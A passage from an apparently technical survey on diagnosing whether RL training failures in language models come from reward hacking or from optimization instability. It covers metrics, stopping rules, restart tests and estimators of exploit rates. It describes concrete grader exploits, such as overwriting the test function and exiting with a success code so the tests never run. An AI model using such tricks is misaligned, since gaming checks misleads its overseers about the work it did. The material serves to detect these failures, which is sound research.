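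Removing any one of the three prevented the collapse. Wang also tried a random bonus that had the same variance but that the policy couldn't learn to earn. Success late in training fell to 23.4%, compared with 49.5% without a bonus, but it never stayed at zero. This suggests that amplified noise did some of the damage and that the complete collapse also required an exploitable reward.

### The same collapse without a reward to exploit

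In other runs, Wang removed the bonus and trained the model to write the correct predictions through an added supervised loss. Predictions then had no effect on the reward. This did no harm to the 4-billion-parameter model, but three runs of the 8-billion-parameter model that differed only in their seed ended in two very different ways:

- One fell to zero success by step 20 and stayed there for the remaining 130 steps.
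- Another scored zero at three evaluations between steps 20 and 30, then recovered and finished at 85.0% on the test games, compared with 45.0% for ordinary GRPO.
- The third reached 71.9% before dropping to zero around step 85.

Halving the weight of the added loss prevented the collapse in a rerun of the first seed. Training on shuffled predictions was also stable. Three seeds are too few for a reliable failure rate, but they show that a model can reach a zero success rate in the same environment with or without an exploitable bonus. They also show the risk of stopping early, since ending the second run at step 30 would have discarded the best of the three.

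### Do exploits change the direction of the updates?

If the reward curve is ambiguous, changes in the weights might be more informative. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, compared a clean run with one in which a 3-billion-parameter model exploited a loophole in the prompts of math problems. For each weight matrix, they took the total change since the start of training, $\Delta W_t=W_t-W_0$, and split it into ranked components:

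$$\Delta W_t=\sum_i\sigma_iu_iv_i^\top.$$

Here $v_i$ selects a feature of the layer's input, $u_i$ is the direction in which the output changes, and $\sigma_i$ is the size of the change. The team measured the cosine similarity between the leading direction $u_1$ at step 20 and at step 80. It averaged about 0.8 across layers in the clean run and roughly 0.2 lower in the hacking run, where it was below 0.1 in some layers. Without intervention, the proxy reward leveled off near 0.9 within about 50 steps, so the rotation was measured over the period in which the exploit took over.

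The team then tried to prevent this rotation with *trusted-direction gradient alignment*. They trained the model briefly on clean examples, found the leading directions of that update, and projected every later reinforcement learning gradient onto them. In ordinary training, the true reward peaked at 0.505 and fell to zero after two passes through the data. With five trusted directions, it peaked at 0.530 and was still 0.529 after two passes. The method delayed the exploit, but projection also removes much of the gradient, which could explain the delay. Projecting onto random directions would show whether the clean directions were responsible.

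An instability could plausibly cause the same rotation. Suppose that the update at step 20 has size $a$ in one output direction, and that later training adds a change of size $b$ at right angles to it, for the same input feature. The similarity between the early and late directions is then

$$\frac{a}{\sqrt{a^2+b^2}},$$

which is 0.71 if $b=a$ and 0.45 if $b=2a$. Any large change in a new direction lowers the similarity, whether it comes from an exploit, a new skill or a biased gradient.

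Studies of unstable training have found related changes of direction, so such a change needn't involve an exploit. According to *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR* (2025), MiLoRA, a method of initializing adapters, fails because its updates turn back toward the dominant directions of the original weights. *Geometry-Preserving Orthonormal Initialization for Low-Rank Adaptation in RLVR* (2026) traces collapses with MiLoRA and a similar method to initial values that enlarge updates along certain directions. In *Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (2026), the internal activations of collapse-prone runs shifted toward the original model's dominant directions before scores fell. None of these studies used the same measure as Deng, Huang and colleagues.

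Some instabilities might leave the similarity high. *GAC* (2026) found that stale rollouts make successive gradients line up too closely. If that alignment began early, the leading direction could stay nearly constant until the run collapsed.

The measure is also unreliable when the largest components are nearly equal in size, because their individual directions aren't well defined (*ISO*, 2026). If the two largest have sizes of 1.00 and 0.99, a tiny change can swap their order and reduce the similarity from 1 to 0. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) found that the leading component accounts for only a small part of an update's total size, although much of the improvement in reasoning depends on it. Deng, Huang and colleagues saw the same gap between the clean and hacking runs when they compared five directions, so their result probably doesn't depend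 on one unstable component.

Their comparison doesn't include a run that has a sound grader but collapses because of stale samples or a high learning rate. Until someone measures the rotation in such a run, a sharp rotation is a reason to read the rollouts but isn't enough to identify the cause.

### Classifying a failure by its repair

A practical way to classify these cases is by what needs fixing. If the policy would still learn the exploit with an exact gradient of the same reward, the grader needs fixing. The gradient estimate, which here includes the token weights, the normalization and any added loss, needs fixing if the run would still collapse with a perfect grader.

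| Case | What to repair | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `run_tests()` loophole | Grader | Overwriting the tests earns full reward, so an exact gradient would also reinforce it. |
| Growing mismatch in the 30-billion-parameter model | Gradient estimate | Changing the token weights started or slowed the growth under the same grader. |
| Added prediction loss in the 8-billion-parameter model | Gradient estimate | Predictions earned no reward, and halving the weight of the loss prevented one collapse. |
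| Verma's search agent | Probably both | Changing the reward stopped the hacking, but a run that rewarded only correctness still collapsed. |
| Prediction bonus in ALFWorld | Either prevents the collapse, but both are flawed | Training was healthy without the bonus and also without the division by the standard deviation. |

In the ALFWorld case, the bonus didn't improve the agent, and the division used for normalization could amplify the next small bonus someone adds, so removing only one of them leaves the other problem in place.

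## Which logged measurements separate an exploit from an optimization failure?

A logged measurement helps an engineer decide whether to repair the grader or the update process only if an exploit and an optimization failure would affect it differently. For example, a fall in held-out accuracy fits an exploit and an oversized learning rate about equally well. If the training reward is still rising while accuracy falls, an exploit fits much better, because unstable updates usually lower both.

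Practical guides often skip this comparison, though different causes can produce the same reward curve. The reward improved and then collapsed with mismatched engines in the VeXact experiments and with the prediction bonus in Wang's household tasks. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes this pattern to a learning rate that is too high or a KL penalty that is too weak, and recommends cutting the learning rate by a factor of two to five.

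### What each cause predicts

The table compares an exploit with two kinds of optimization failure and with a *measurement fault*, in which the grader, the held-out test or the log records the policy's behavior incorrectly. A dagger (†) marks an entry inferred from how the cause works. The other entries come from training runs or Verma's catalog of failures.

| Measurement | Exploit | Engine mismatch | Staleness or learning rate | Measurement fault |
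|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training reward | Usually rises, but can hold steady or collapse | Often rises, then falls | Often rises, then falls abruptly | Can jump or fall when the scoring or software changes† |
| Independently graded score | Lags behind the reward and often falls | Falls with the reward | Falls with the reward | Steady if only the log is wrong†; falls alone if the test is faulty |
| Loss and gradient norm | No characteristic change† | Gradient norm can spike, sometimes only after the reward has fallen | Gradient norm can spike just before the collapse | Normal if only the log is wrong† |
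| Entropy | Falls if one trick takes over† | Can fall to zero | Can fall before the collapse | Normal if only the log is wrong† |
| KL | Divergence from the reference model can rise | Divergence between old and new policies can stay flat | Divergence between sampler and trainer can rise sharply | Normal if only the log is wrong† |
| Engine probability gap at equal weights | Little change† | Large or growing, sometimes in only a few tokens | Can grow at a high learning rate | Little change† |
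| Response length | Can rise or fall | No consistent direction† | Can surge before the collapse | Stuck at the limit if the system cuts responses off |
| Per-prompt rewards | Split while the exploit spreads, then uniformly high† | Uniformly low after a complete collapse† | Uniformly low after a complete collapse† | Wrong for one type of answer or prompt† |

The independently graded score best separates an exploit from an optimization failure. In the stale-sample runs of Song and colleagues, training and validation reward fell together. In the rubric experiments of Wang and colleagues, the proxy and clean scores stayed fairly close in the two runs where the model never learned the exploit, unlike in the runs with hacking. Those two runs are a useful control because they had the same kind of flawed reward. However, buggy honest solutions can also widen the gap between the proxy and clean scores,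 as in EleutherAI's runs.

The gap between the probabilities computed by the training and inference engines is the next most useful measurement, since a flaw in the grader has no direct effect on how the two engines round their numbers. In *Ring-Zero* (2026), which describes the training of a trillion-parameter model, the gap grew without limit in a run with no KL penalty, entropy collapsed, and the reward eventually crashed. With the penalty, the gap stayed small and the reward improved steadily. The setup was also off-policy, so stale weights may have contributed to the gap. An engineer has to compare the engines at the same weights to separate the effect of stale weights from that of rounding.

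Response length is much less informative. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) trained models on rewards computed from their own outputs instead of from test results. With a reward based on next-token entropy, responses grew to the maximum length or shrank to under 1,400 tokens, depending on the number of rollouts per prompt. In two runs where responses shrank, accuracy fell from a peak of 15.4% to 12.9% in one and from 14.9% to 13.1% in the other. Adding a KL penalty to the setup that had produced long responses made them shrink instead. An exploit can therefore lengthen or shorten responses. An optimization failure can also lengthen them, as Zhang and colleagues saw before a collapse that they traced to noisy updates.

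The spread of rewards across responses to the same prompt provides information that entropy and response length don't. *RAGEN-2* (2026) trained agents and found that this spread had a rank correlation of 0.63 with task reward, but only −0.14 with entropy and 0.12 with response length. When the spread is zero, the mean reward shows whether the prompt always fails or always scores well. If it always scores well, only an independent grader can tell whether the responses are solutions or cheats.

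### Classifying a change by the direction of two scores

*When RLHF Fails* (Abahana, 2026) classifies changes by comparing the proxy reward with an outside judge's score. If the proxy reward rises while the judge's score falls, the change counts as reward hacking. If both fall, it counts as optimization collapse.

The experiments used policies about the size of GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019. The proxy reward came from a *reward model* trained to predict which responses people prefer. Claude, the main judge, rated each response for helpfulness from 1 to 10, and an OpenAI model was a second judge. Abahana compared responses to the same 64 prompts at successive checkpoints, which gave 1,920 before-and-after pairs across all training methods.

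"Aggressive" PPO, a version with no KL penalty, had the highest rate of hacking, with 37 of its 256 pairs (14.45%) meeting the definition. Another 136 pairs fit none of the four clear outcomes because at least one score hadn't changed.

| Proxy reward | Judge's score | Abahana's label | Pairs under aggressive PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | Stable alignment | 26 |
| Up | Down | Reward hacking | 37 |
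| Down | Down | Optimization collapse | 27 |
| Down | Up | Proxy under-alignment | 30 |

Abahana also trained a logistic regression to predict hacking from measurements taken before each change. Given one pair that became a hack and one that didn't, the model ranked the hack as riskier 82.1% of the time. It caught 79% of the hacks, but only 17% of the pairs it flagged were hacks, because hacks made up just 6.6% of the test pairs.

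### Could noise produce the same counts?

Suppose that training had no effect on quality and that both scores simply fluctuated from one checkpoint to the next. If the fluctuations are independent and equally likely to go up or down, the four outcomes should be equally common. The 120 clear outcomes under aggressive PPO would then split into about 30 each. A chi-square test measures how far the real counts are from that split:

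$$\chi^2=\frac{(26-30)^2+(37-30)^2+(27-30)^2+(30-30)^2}{30}\approx2.5 .$$

With three degrees of freedom, chance alone gives a chi-square value at least this large about 48% of the time. Pooling all the training methods gives counts of 100, 127, 99 and 122, with a chi-square of 5.7 and a corresponding probability of about 13%. Both probabilities are approximate because neighboring pairs share a checkpoint and so aren't independent.

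Noise in the judge's scores could therefore produce the pattern that Abahana interprets as several distinct kinds of failure. The study collected only one score per response from each judge, so the size of that noise is unknown. Some of the hacks still look real. In one, a reply about tax software went from naming real products to inventing "UberTax", and the main judge's score fell from 6 to 2 while the proxy reward rose. The test shows only that the counts don't establish how common such cases were.

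The spread of the 127 hacks across the 64 prompts is consistent with chance. Abahana also argues that hacking is concentrated in particular prompts, because 38 of them had repeated hacks, but random scatter would give about the same number. The most hacks on any prompt was five, and random scatter would give about three prompts with five or more.

The early-warning result has a similar weakness. The strongest predictor of a hack was a high judge score beforehand, and a low proxy reward also raised the predicted risk. Noise would produce both relationships, since a score that is high by luck tends to fall the next time, and one that is low by luck tends to rise. Abahana also split the pairs at random, so the same prompts and training runs appear in both the training and test data. The early-warning model may do worse on a new run.

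Even with perfect scores, direction alone wouldn't identify the cause:

- In the chart experiment by Yao and colleagues, accuracy rose slightly while the formatting reward soared, so Abahana's rule would label it stable alignment.
- In Wang's household tasks, a policy that exploited the prediction bonus lost nearly all of its task reward, so the rule would label it a collapse.
- Verma describes a fault in which training and evaluation wrap the prompt in different chat templates. The training reward rises and the test score falls, so the rule would label it reward hacking. The sign of this fault is that malformed outputs are common in evaluation but absent in training.

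The size and timing of the gap between training reward and test score are more useful than whether each one rises or falls. A chat-template fault lowers the test score from the first evaluation, while a gap caused by an exploit should appear only as the exploit spreads.

### Why gradient cosine warns late

Two studies of stale rollouts tested whether successive gradients give an earlier warning than the scores do. They measured the cosine similarity between the gradients $g_t$ and $g_{t-1}$ of consecutive updates,

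$$c_t=\frac{\langle g_t,g_{t-1}\rangle}{\|g_t\|\,\|g_{t-1}\|},$$

which is near 1 when both point the same way and near 0 when they are unrelated.

*GAC* calls this cosine a leading indicator. It reports training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on math problems with rollouts of different ages. The cosine stayed near zero with fresh rollouts. With rollouts 16 updates old, it began to rise around step 80, and the run collapsed around step 150. With rollouts eight updates old, it spiked around step 180, and the run collapsed around step 220.

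Song and colleagues used the same measurement and found that it gave less warning of a collapse. At high learning rates, the cosine was elevated for much of the short time before the collapse. Close to the stability boundary, it fell to about 0.05 after the early gains and rose again only shortly before the reward dropped. This happened with all three random seeds. Stable runs also had a high cosine at first, while their reward was climbing, so an early rise doesn't reliably predict a collapse.

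Song and colleagues explain the late warning through a difference between the gradient and the step that Adam takes. Under some simplifying assumptions,

$$c_t\approx\frac{\text{SNR}_t}{1+\text{SNR}_t},\qquad \text{SNR}_t=\sum_j w_j\rho_j^2,$$

where $\rho_j$ is the average gradient for weight $j$ divided by the size of its noise, and $w_j$ is that weight's share of the total gradient noise. The cosine therefore mostly reflects the weights with large, noisy gradients. Adam's normalization, by contrast, lets weights with tiny gradients move as far as the others.

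For example, suppose a block of weights contributes one millionth of the total noise but has a very consistent gradient, with $\rho=10$. If the other weights have no consistent direction, the signal-to-noise ratio is $10^{-6}\times10^2=10^{-4}$, and the cosine is about 0.0001. Adam would still move the block in nearly the same direction at every step, so the policy could drift a long way before the cosine rose. The team hasn't shown that the drift in its runs occurred in such a block. Comparing the steps Adam applied, instead of the raw gradients, would test this.

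Neither study measured the cosine in a run with an exploit. As an exploit spreads, successive updates reinforce the same behavior, which could also raise the cosine. The cosine therefore can't yet distinguish an exploit from an optimization failure, and neither can the rotation of weight updates that Deng and colleagues found in a hacking run.

### Growing tails behind stable averages

Averages can also hide a problem that affects only a small share of tokens. Microsoft's *Diagnosing instability in production-scale agent reinforcement learning* (2026) describes this in agents that use tools. For each token, the team computed the absolute log-ratio between its probabilities under the current policy and a reference policy. They then tracked the 95th percentile, which only 5% of tokens exceed, separately for text before and after a tool call.

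This percentile grew steadily during training in contexts that followed tool calls, but stayed flat or fell in text-only contexts. Loss, reward, entropy and average KL meanwhile remained stable. Microsoft attributes the growth to tool outputs, which can put the model in situations where the reference policy gives the model's next tokens very low probability. Small policy changes then produce large ratios. Restricting what the tools could return suppressed the growth.

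This may not show up in the average. For example, suppose 10% of tokens follow a tool call and the typical log-ratio is 0.10 everywhere. If it then triples to 0.30 after tool calls and falls to 0.08 elsewhere, the overall average is $0.1\times0.30+0.9\times0.08=0.102$, almost the same as before.

The evidence is preliminary. Microsoft describes the experiments as small and short, and presents the pattern as qualitative, without precise thresholds. It doesn't report how often growing tails led to a collapse. Effective sample size also declined, but Microsoft treats this as supporting evidence because the value depends on the window and batch structure. What the ratio measures also depends on the reference policy. If Microsoft used a frozen starting model rather than the older policy in GRPO's importance ratio, a growing tail shows that the policy has drifted, but not necessarily that its gradients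 have become noisier.

An exploit could also produce a tail in the divergence from the reference policy. If the model learns to cheat through a tool, its behavior after tool calls will move far from the reference policy's. A tail in the gap between two engines running the same weights is better evidence of an optimization problem, because that gap doesn't depend on how far the policy has moved.

*LongCat-Next* (2026) found that the gap between the sampler's and trainer's probabilities can be confined to a single token. In responses that set off a collapse, the sampler might give one token a probability above 0.4 while the trainer gave it about 0.01. The other tokens differed by about 0.001 on average. In a response of 1,000 tokens, one gap of 0.44 raises the average difference only from 0.001 to about 0.0014 and barely changes the 95th percentile. The team counted the responses in each batch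 that had at least one token with a gap above 0.4. It also filtered on the gap at each token, because averaging the probability ratios over a response can hide an extreme one.

### Combining alarms

Verma reports that most failed runs show warning signs 30 to 100 steps before the reward visibly breaks, and considers entropy the most predictive sign. Verma suggests investigating when entropy stays below 0.10 for about ten steps or when KL to the reference model exceeds about 0.5, but presents these thresholds as starting points that each team should adjust.

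One low-entropy reading isn't enough to stop a run, because entropy measures how confident the policy is and not whether it is right. If a model chooses between two options and picks one of them 98% of the time, the entropy of that choice is

$$-(0.98\ln0.98+0.02\ln0.02)\approx0.098,$$

which is below Verma's threshold whether the favored option is correct or wrong. Successful training often makes a policy more confident. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026), entropy declined when the reward gave partial credit for overlapping words and stayed high when it required an exact match. The gradient norm stayed bounded in all nine runs.

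Stable entropy doesn't guarantee learning. Verma trained a 14-billion-parameter model to fix software bugs, and in the first run its entropy fell from 0.42 to 0.03 within 30 steps. The reward spread went to zero and the responses became identical. In the second run, a new clipping rule and a small KL penalty kept the entropy up. In the third, entropy was stable but the reward declined. Only the fourth run had a stable reward signal.

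Verma therefore recommends stopping a run only when several measurements agree, or when one of them indicates an outright fault:

| Measurements | Action |
|---|---|
| Entropy below its threshold, but scores still vary and the held-out score is rising | Warn and save a checkpoint |
| Entropy low for a sustained period, little reward spread, and a flat or falling held-out score | Stop |
| Invalid numbers, an explosion in the largest importance ratio, or malformed outputs only in evaluation | Stop immediately |
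| A spike in KL and a falling held-out score | Stop or return to an earlier checkpoint |

Requiring measurements to agree reduces false alarms most when they are unrelated. If two independent measurements each give a false alarm 10% of the time, both do so only 1% of the time. Entropy and reward spread are weakly correlated in *RAGEN-2*, which suggests that combining them is worthwhile.

This rule is slow because Verma's sample code averages entropy over three readings and reward spread over ten, and also needs a recent held-out score. Song and colleagues evaluated their models every 25 updates, and their fastest collapses came at update 32, so the rule could have used at most one evaluation of a trained checkpoint before those collapses.

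The stopping rule also doesn't identify the cause. Low entropy, no reward spread and a falling held-out score are consistent with both a policy that has collapsed into one useless response and one that has learned to cheat on every problem. The mean training reward separates these cases because it would be low in the first and near its maximum in the second.

The code can miss an exploit because it leaves out the table's rule about KL. It lets a run continue if the reward is rising, entropy is normal and the held-out score is falling. Verma's own search agent had a steady reward and falling accuracy for part of its run, and this code would have raised no alarm unless another measurement had crossed its threshold. An alarm on a widening gap between the training reward and an independent score would cover this case. The alarm should first check for malformed outputs that appear only in evaluation,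 since a chat-template fault can open the same gap.

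## Which checks and re-runs settle the cause?

An alarm shows when a run went wrong but rarely shows the cause. An engineer can first look for the cause in stored data, which takes minutes or hours, and repeat part of the training only if the cause is still unclear. This works only if the system has saved checkpoints from before and after the run went wrong, the optimizer's state, and the rollouts with their scores and the sampler's token probabilities.

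### Checks on stored data

The table lists these checks roughly from cheapest to most expensive, with the result to expect under each cause.

| Check | Exploit | Engine mismatch | Stale samples or oversized steps | Measurement fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read rollouts from before and after | High-scoring responses share a new trick | Responses get worse without a rewarded trick | Responses get worse without a rewarded trick | Little change in the text |
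| Regrade both sets independently | Independent score lags behind the reward | Both scores move together | Both scores move together | Scores disagree for one type of answer, or the log disagrees with a repeat of its own grader |
| Sample both checkpoints on the same prompts | Reward still differs | Reward still differs | Reward still differs | Difference disappears if only the log or the mix of prompts changed |
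| Score one checkpoint with both engines | Small gap | Large gap, perhaps in only a few tokens | Usually a small gap, but it can grow at a high learning rate | Small gap |

An engineer can check whether an exploit caused a large jump in reward by reading a small sample of rollouts. If a pass-or-fail reward rises by 0.35 because of an exploit, at least 35% of the later rollouts must use it. The chance that 20 random later rollouts contain no example is at most $0.65^{20}$, or about 1 in 5,500. The engineer still has to recognize the exploit, and searching for suspicious words is unreliable. At an early checkpoint in a fine-tuning experiment by EleutherAI, the reasoning for 35 of 56 exploits contained no word such as "exploit", "cheat" or "bypass". At a later checkpoint, this was true of only 32 of 192.

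Strange text doesn't prove that the model is cheating. *ProofVerifier* (2026) trained models to judge mathematical proofs and found that accuracy occasionally dropped suddenly during training. Just before these drops, the reasoning often became visibly odd, though the final verdict could still be correct. A grader that checks only the verdict would miss the odd reasoning.

If the later rollouts share a suspicious feature, the engineer can test whether the grader gives it higher scores by comparing responses to the same prompt with and without the feature. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes such a test. OpenAI's models had begun to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors, and 66.7% of ChatGPT's mentions of goblins came from the 2.5% of responses that used a "Nerdy" personality. OpenAI compared training outputs that contained these words with outputs for the same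 task that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward for the Nerdy personality tended to be higher for the outputs that contained them.

Responses with a feature may also be better in other ways, so comparing them with responses that lack it can mislead. A more direct test is to remove the feature from a stored response and grade it again. If a program passes with its own version of the test function but fails without it, the reward came from that function.

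Regrading should use a grader that shares as little code as possible with the original. Rerunning the original grader on the old rollouts also helps, because a changed score points to a fault in the scoring. Yao and colleagues add that a growing gap between reward and true performance can't show whether training created the hacking, since the starting model may already have hacked. The engineer can check this by grading the starting model's responses to the same prompts and counting how many prompts went from an honest response to a hack and how many went the other way.

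To compare the engines, the engineer loads the same checkpoint into both and has them score the same stored text. If the gap between their scores is small at every checkpoint before a collapse, rounding is an unlikely cause. A large gap is harder to interpret because noisy updates can enlarge it, but it is stronger evidence for rounding if it appeared before the reward changed.

A low KL between the old and new policies doesn't rule out a mismatch, so it can't replace this check. *SofT-GRPO* (2025) trained models that reason with blends of tokens, and training collapsed under some settings. This KL stayed below $10^{-5}$, compared with $10^{-3}$ or more in collapses that others had traced to numerical precision, so the paper considers a precision problem less likely. But in *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference*, this KL stayed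 nearly flat during the early reward drop.

### Restarting from an earlier checkpoint

Stored data can show what the policy did and how the engines differed, but a restart can test whether removing a suspected cause prevents the failure. Each restart should begin at the same checkpoint and change only one thing.

| Change | Exploit | Engine mismatch | Stale samples | Oversized steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
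| None | Likely to recur if the exploit was already present | Likely to recur | Likely to recur | Likely to recur |
| Random seed | May recur at another step or not at all | Likely to recur | Likely to recur at a similar step | Likely to recur |
| Patched grader | Does not recur | Recurs | Recurs | Recurs |
| Exactly matched engines | Recurs | Does not recur | Recurs | Recurs |
| Fresh rollouts | Recurs | Recurs | Does not recur | May recur |
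| Lower learning rate | Delayed or prevented | Delayed or prevented | Delayed or prevented | Delayed or prevented |

The unchanged restart is the control, because restarting can remove a problem by itself. It empties the queue of stale rollouts, may change the random numbers, and clears Adam's running averages if nobody saved them. If the unchanged run stays healthy, a healthy run with a patched grader isn't evidence that the grader caused the problem.

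The checkpoint must also predate the damage. In Wang's household tasks, removing the division by the standard deviation prevented the collapse but couldn't reverse it, so a remedy that fails when applied after a collapse may still have targeted the right cause.

Several failed remedies don't identify the remaining cause either. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) describes models with 4 billion and 14 billion parameters that kept collapsing in reinforcement learning after certain kinds of earlier training. The team tried four changes:

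- It reduced the share of rollouts cut off at the length limit from 5% to 1%.
- It made four smaller updates per batch of rollouts instead of one.
- It doubled the batch size in the earlier supervised training.
- It doubled the learning rate in that supervised training.

None of the changes removed the collapse, and the last one made the larger model collapse sooner. The paper concludes that the starting checkpoint was the source of the instability. That is plausible, but the changes didn't include a lower learning rate in reinforcement learning, a different grader or matched engines. The second change also made the rollouts staler. Training a different starting checkpoint with the same reinforcement learning settings tests the explanation more directly.

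### Why recovery at a lower learning rate proves little

A lower learning rate slows everything the model learns, including exploits. In the simplified model of an exploit's spread, each update moves the policy in proportion to the learning rate, so a tenfold cut makes the spread take about ten times as many steps. The collapse that Song and colleagues found would also take about ten times as many steps. If a run failed after 100 steps, a re-run at a tenth of the learning rate could therefore look healthy for several hundred steps, whether the cause was an optimization failure or reward hacking.

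Extending the re-run to ten times the original number of steps would be more informative, but it would take ten times as much compute. Even then, the lower learning rate may have changed more than the speed of learning. Zhang and colleagues found that reducing the learning rate also helped keep entropy higher, and entropy affects which responses the model tries.

A result is useful to the extent that the two explanations give it different probabilities. Bayes' rule expresses this as

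$$\frac{P(\text{exploit}\mid\text{result})}{P(\text{instability}\mid\text{result})}
=\frac{P(\text{exploit})}{P(\text{instability})}\times
\frac{P(\text{result}\mid\text{exploit})}{P(\text{result}\mid\text{instability})}.$$

Suppose a re-run at a lower learning rate would stay healthy 80% of the time if an exploit caused the original failure and 90% of the time if an instability did. A healthy re-run then shifts the odds toward instability by a factor of only $0.9/0.8\approx1.1$. If a patched grader would prevent 95% of failures caused by an exploit but only 10% of those caused by instability, a healthy re-run with that grader shifts the odds toward an exploit by a factor of $0.95/0.10=9.5$. These percentages are made up, and an engineer would have to estimate the real ones from earlier runs.

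A re-run with a KL penalty, like one with a lower learning rate, is weak evidence of the cause, because the penalty holds the policy near the reference model regardless of why it was drifting. Verma recommends a penalty of at least 0.005 against reward hacking in which the model repeats itself, and used one of 0.001 as part of a remedy for an entropy collapse.

Patching the grader is a more selective intervention, but it can also affect an instability. If the patched grader rejects many correct answers, more groups will contain only failures, and the policy will receive fewer reward updates. The engineer can check for this by using the patched grader to rescore rollouts from before the exploit appeared. The scores should change only where the original grader made a mistake.

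Matching the engines exactly, as in the VeXact experiments, leaves the reward unchanged. But matched engines may sample more slowly, which changes how stale the rollouts are in an asynchronous system, so the engineer has to hold staleness fixed. The new rounding also changes some sampled tokens, much as a new seed would, so one healthy run could be luck.

Either fresher rollouts or a lower learning rate can prevent the same collapse. In Song and colleagues' sweeps, stability depended on the product of the learning rate and the interval between weight copies. So if changing one of them prevents a collapse, the other may still have been set badly.

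### An invented case

Suppose a model is learning to write programs, and the grader gives each program 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. Between steps 400 and 420, the mean reward rises from 0.45 to 0.80. The loss and gradient norm look normal, and nobody has changed the software.

The engineer reads 20 rollouts from each step. None of the early programs contains a command to quit with a success code, but nine of the later ones do. The grader checks only that code, so these programs pass without running the tests. EleutherAI includes the same trick in its collection of exploits. The nine programs might still have passed if the tests had run.

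To find out, the engineer deletes the command from 1,000 stored programs from each step and runs all the tests on them. The independent score is 0.44 at step 400 and 0.38 at step 420. About 42% of the step 420 programs therefore earned a reward without solving the problem, which is more than enough to explain the rise of 0.35.

Two more checks test for other causes. On the same 200 prompts, the two checkpoints earn 0.46 and 0.79 from the original grader, so a different mix of problems didn't cause the jump. When both engines score the same text, their log-probabilities differ by about 0.002 per token at each checkpoint, with no large outliers, so there is no reason to suspect a mismatch between them.

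The engineer then restarts six runs from step 390. Three keep the original grader, and their rewards all pass 0.75 by step 440. The other three use a grader that requires a report from the tests, and their rewards stay between 0.43 and 0.50 until step 480. If the grader made no difference and three of the six runs were going to jump anyway, the chance that those three would be the ones with the original grader is one in $\binom63=20$.

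The engineer concludes that the model learned an exploit and keeps the patched grader. Before continuing from step 390, the engineer searches earlier rollouts for the quit command. If the command was already common by step 390, an earlier checkpoint is safer.

Now suppose the independent score at step 420 had been 0.78 instead of 0.38. The nine programs would still contain the quit command, but nearly all the rewarded programs would be correct. At most about 0.02 of the reward would depend on skipping the tests, so the exploit couldn't explain the jump.

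The engineer would still need to fix the grader, because a wrong program could use the same command to earn full reward. But they could keep the 20 steps of training, and would expect reward to climb after a restart with the patched grader as well. They would not yet know whether the model had learned something new or had begun to give its most common answers more consistently. To help find out, they could sample many programs for new problems from both checkpoints and check whether the later model solves problems that the earlier one almost never solved.

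### Estimating an exploit's probability before it is common

Rollouts from before a jump may not show the exploit if it was still rare. If the exploit occurred at a rate of 0.00029, an engineer would need about 10,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. EleutherAI tried to estimate such rates with fewer samples by steering the model toward exploits and then correcting for the steering.

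The method, called *reasoning interpolation*, starts by training a copy of the model on coding problems paired with exploits, without any reasoning in between. This copy, the *donor*, then writes its own reasoning before attempting a problem. The original model receives the first few words of that reasoning and completes the response. If $q(y)$ is the donor's probability of writing the opening $y$, $p(y)$ is the original model's, and $E_i$ is 1 when completion $i$ contains an exploit, the estimated exploit rate for one problem is

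$$\hat p=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}E_i\,\frac{p(y_i)}{q(y_i)}.$$

Suppose the donor uses a certain opening 20% of the time, the original model uses it 0.01% of the time, and half of the completions that follow it are exploits. In 100 samples, about 20 would have this opening, and about 10 of those would be exploits. Each exploit gets a weight of $0.0001/0.2=0.0005$, so the opening adds $10\times0.0005/100=0.00005$ to the estimate. This equals the original model's true rate of exploits through that opening, $0.0001\times0.5$.

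The estimate is too low if the donor rarely produces the openings that lead the original model to exploits. EleutherAI tested this on GPT-OSS 20B as it learned exploits, and measured the true rate by sampling without the donor's openings.

| Checkpoint | Estimated rate | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3.0\times10^{-9}$ | $2.9\times10^{-4}$ |
| 6 | $5.0\times10^{-5}$ | $3.0\times10^{-3}$ |
| 15 | $5.0\times10^{-8}$ | $4.5\times10^{-3}$ |
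| 44 | 0.012 | 0.066 |
| 100 | 1.1 | 0.44 |

The early estimates were about 60 to 100,000 times too low. At checkpoint 100, the estimated probability exceeded 1, which is impossible and shows how noisy the method is. EleutherAI attributes the early errors to the donor's openings, which steered the model toward deliberate cheating, while most exploits came from ordinary reasoning that happened to produce exploitative code.

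An underestimate this large could make a dangerous run look safe. If the exploit rate stayed constant over 400 steps of 2,048 rollouts each, the estimate at checkpoint 1 would predict about 0.002 exploits, while the measured rate would predict about 240.

EleutherAI tried to predict which types of exploit would eventually appear in more than 10% of responses, and the trend in its estimates was more useful than their level. The slope over the first few checkpoints ranked every type that reached this threshold above every type that didn't. Predictions using openings written by Claude, a model that hadn't been trained on the exploits, were little better than chance.

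This was an easy test with only 16 cases, and in eight of the ten negative cases the model had trained on unrelated data. GPT-OSS also learned the exploits by supervised fine-tuning, so the experiment doesn't show whether the trend would predict hacking in reinforcement learning. For an unexplained jump, a rising estimate at earlier checkpoints would be a reason to look harder for that exploit. A low estimate wouldn't rule it out, and the method can't reveal a type of exploit that the donor wasn't trained on.

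### Recording what changed

Verma recommends writing a postmortem before relaunching a failed run. The template asks for:

- the one variable that differs from the previous run
- the symptom, a second signal that confirms it, and the step at which the symptom appeared
- the suspected cause and the confirmed root cause
- the fix and whether it worked
- the versions of the model and software, a fingerprint of the tokenizer, the type of loss, the seeds and the evaluation script

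Another version in the book adds a ranked list of hypotheses and an automatic check to catch the same failure next time. Verma's main rule is to change one variable per run, since the changed variable is usually the cause of a new failure. The rule works best when a previous run was healthy, but an exploit can also appear in the middle of a run when nobody has changed anything.

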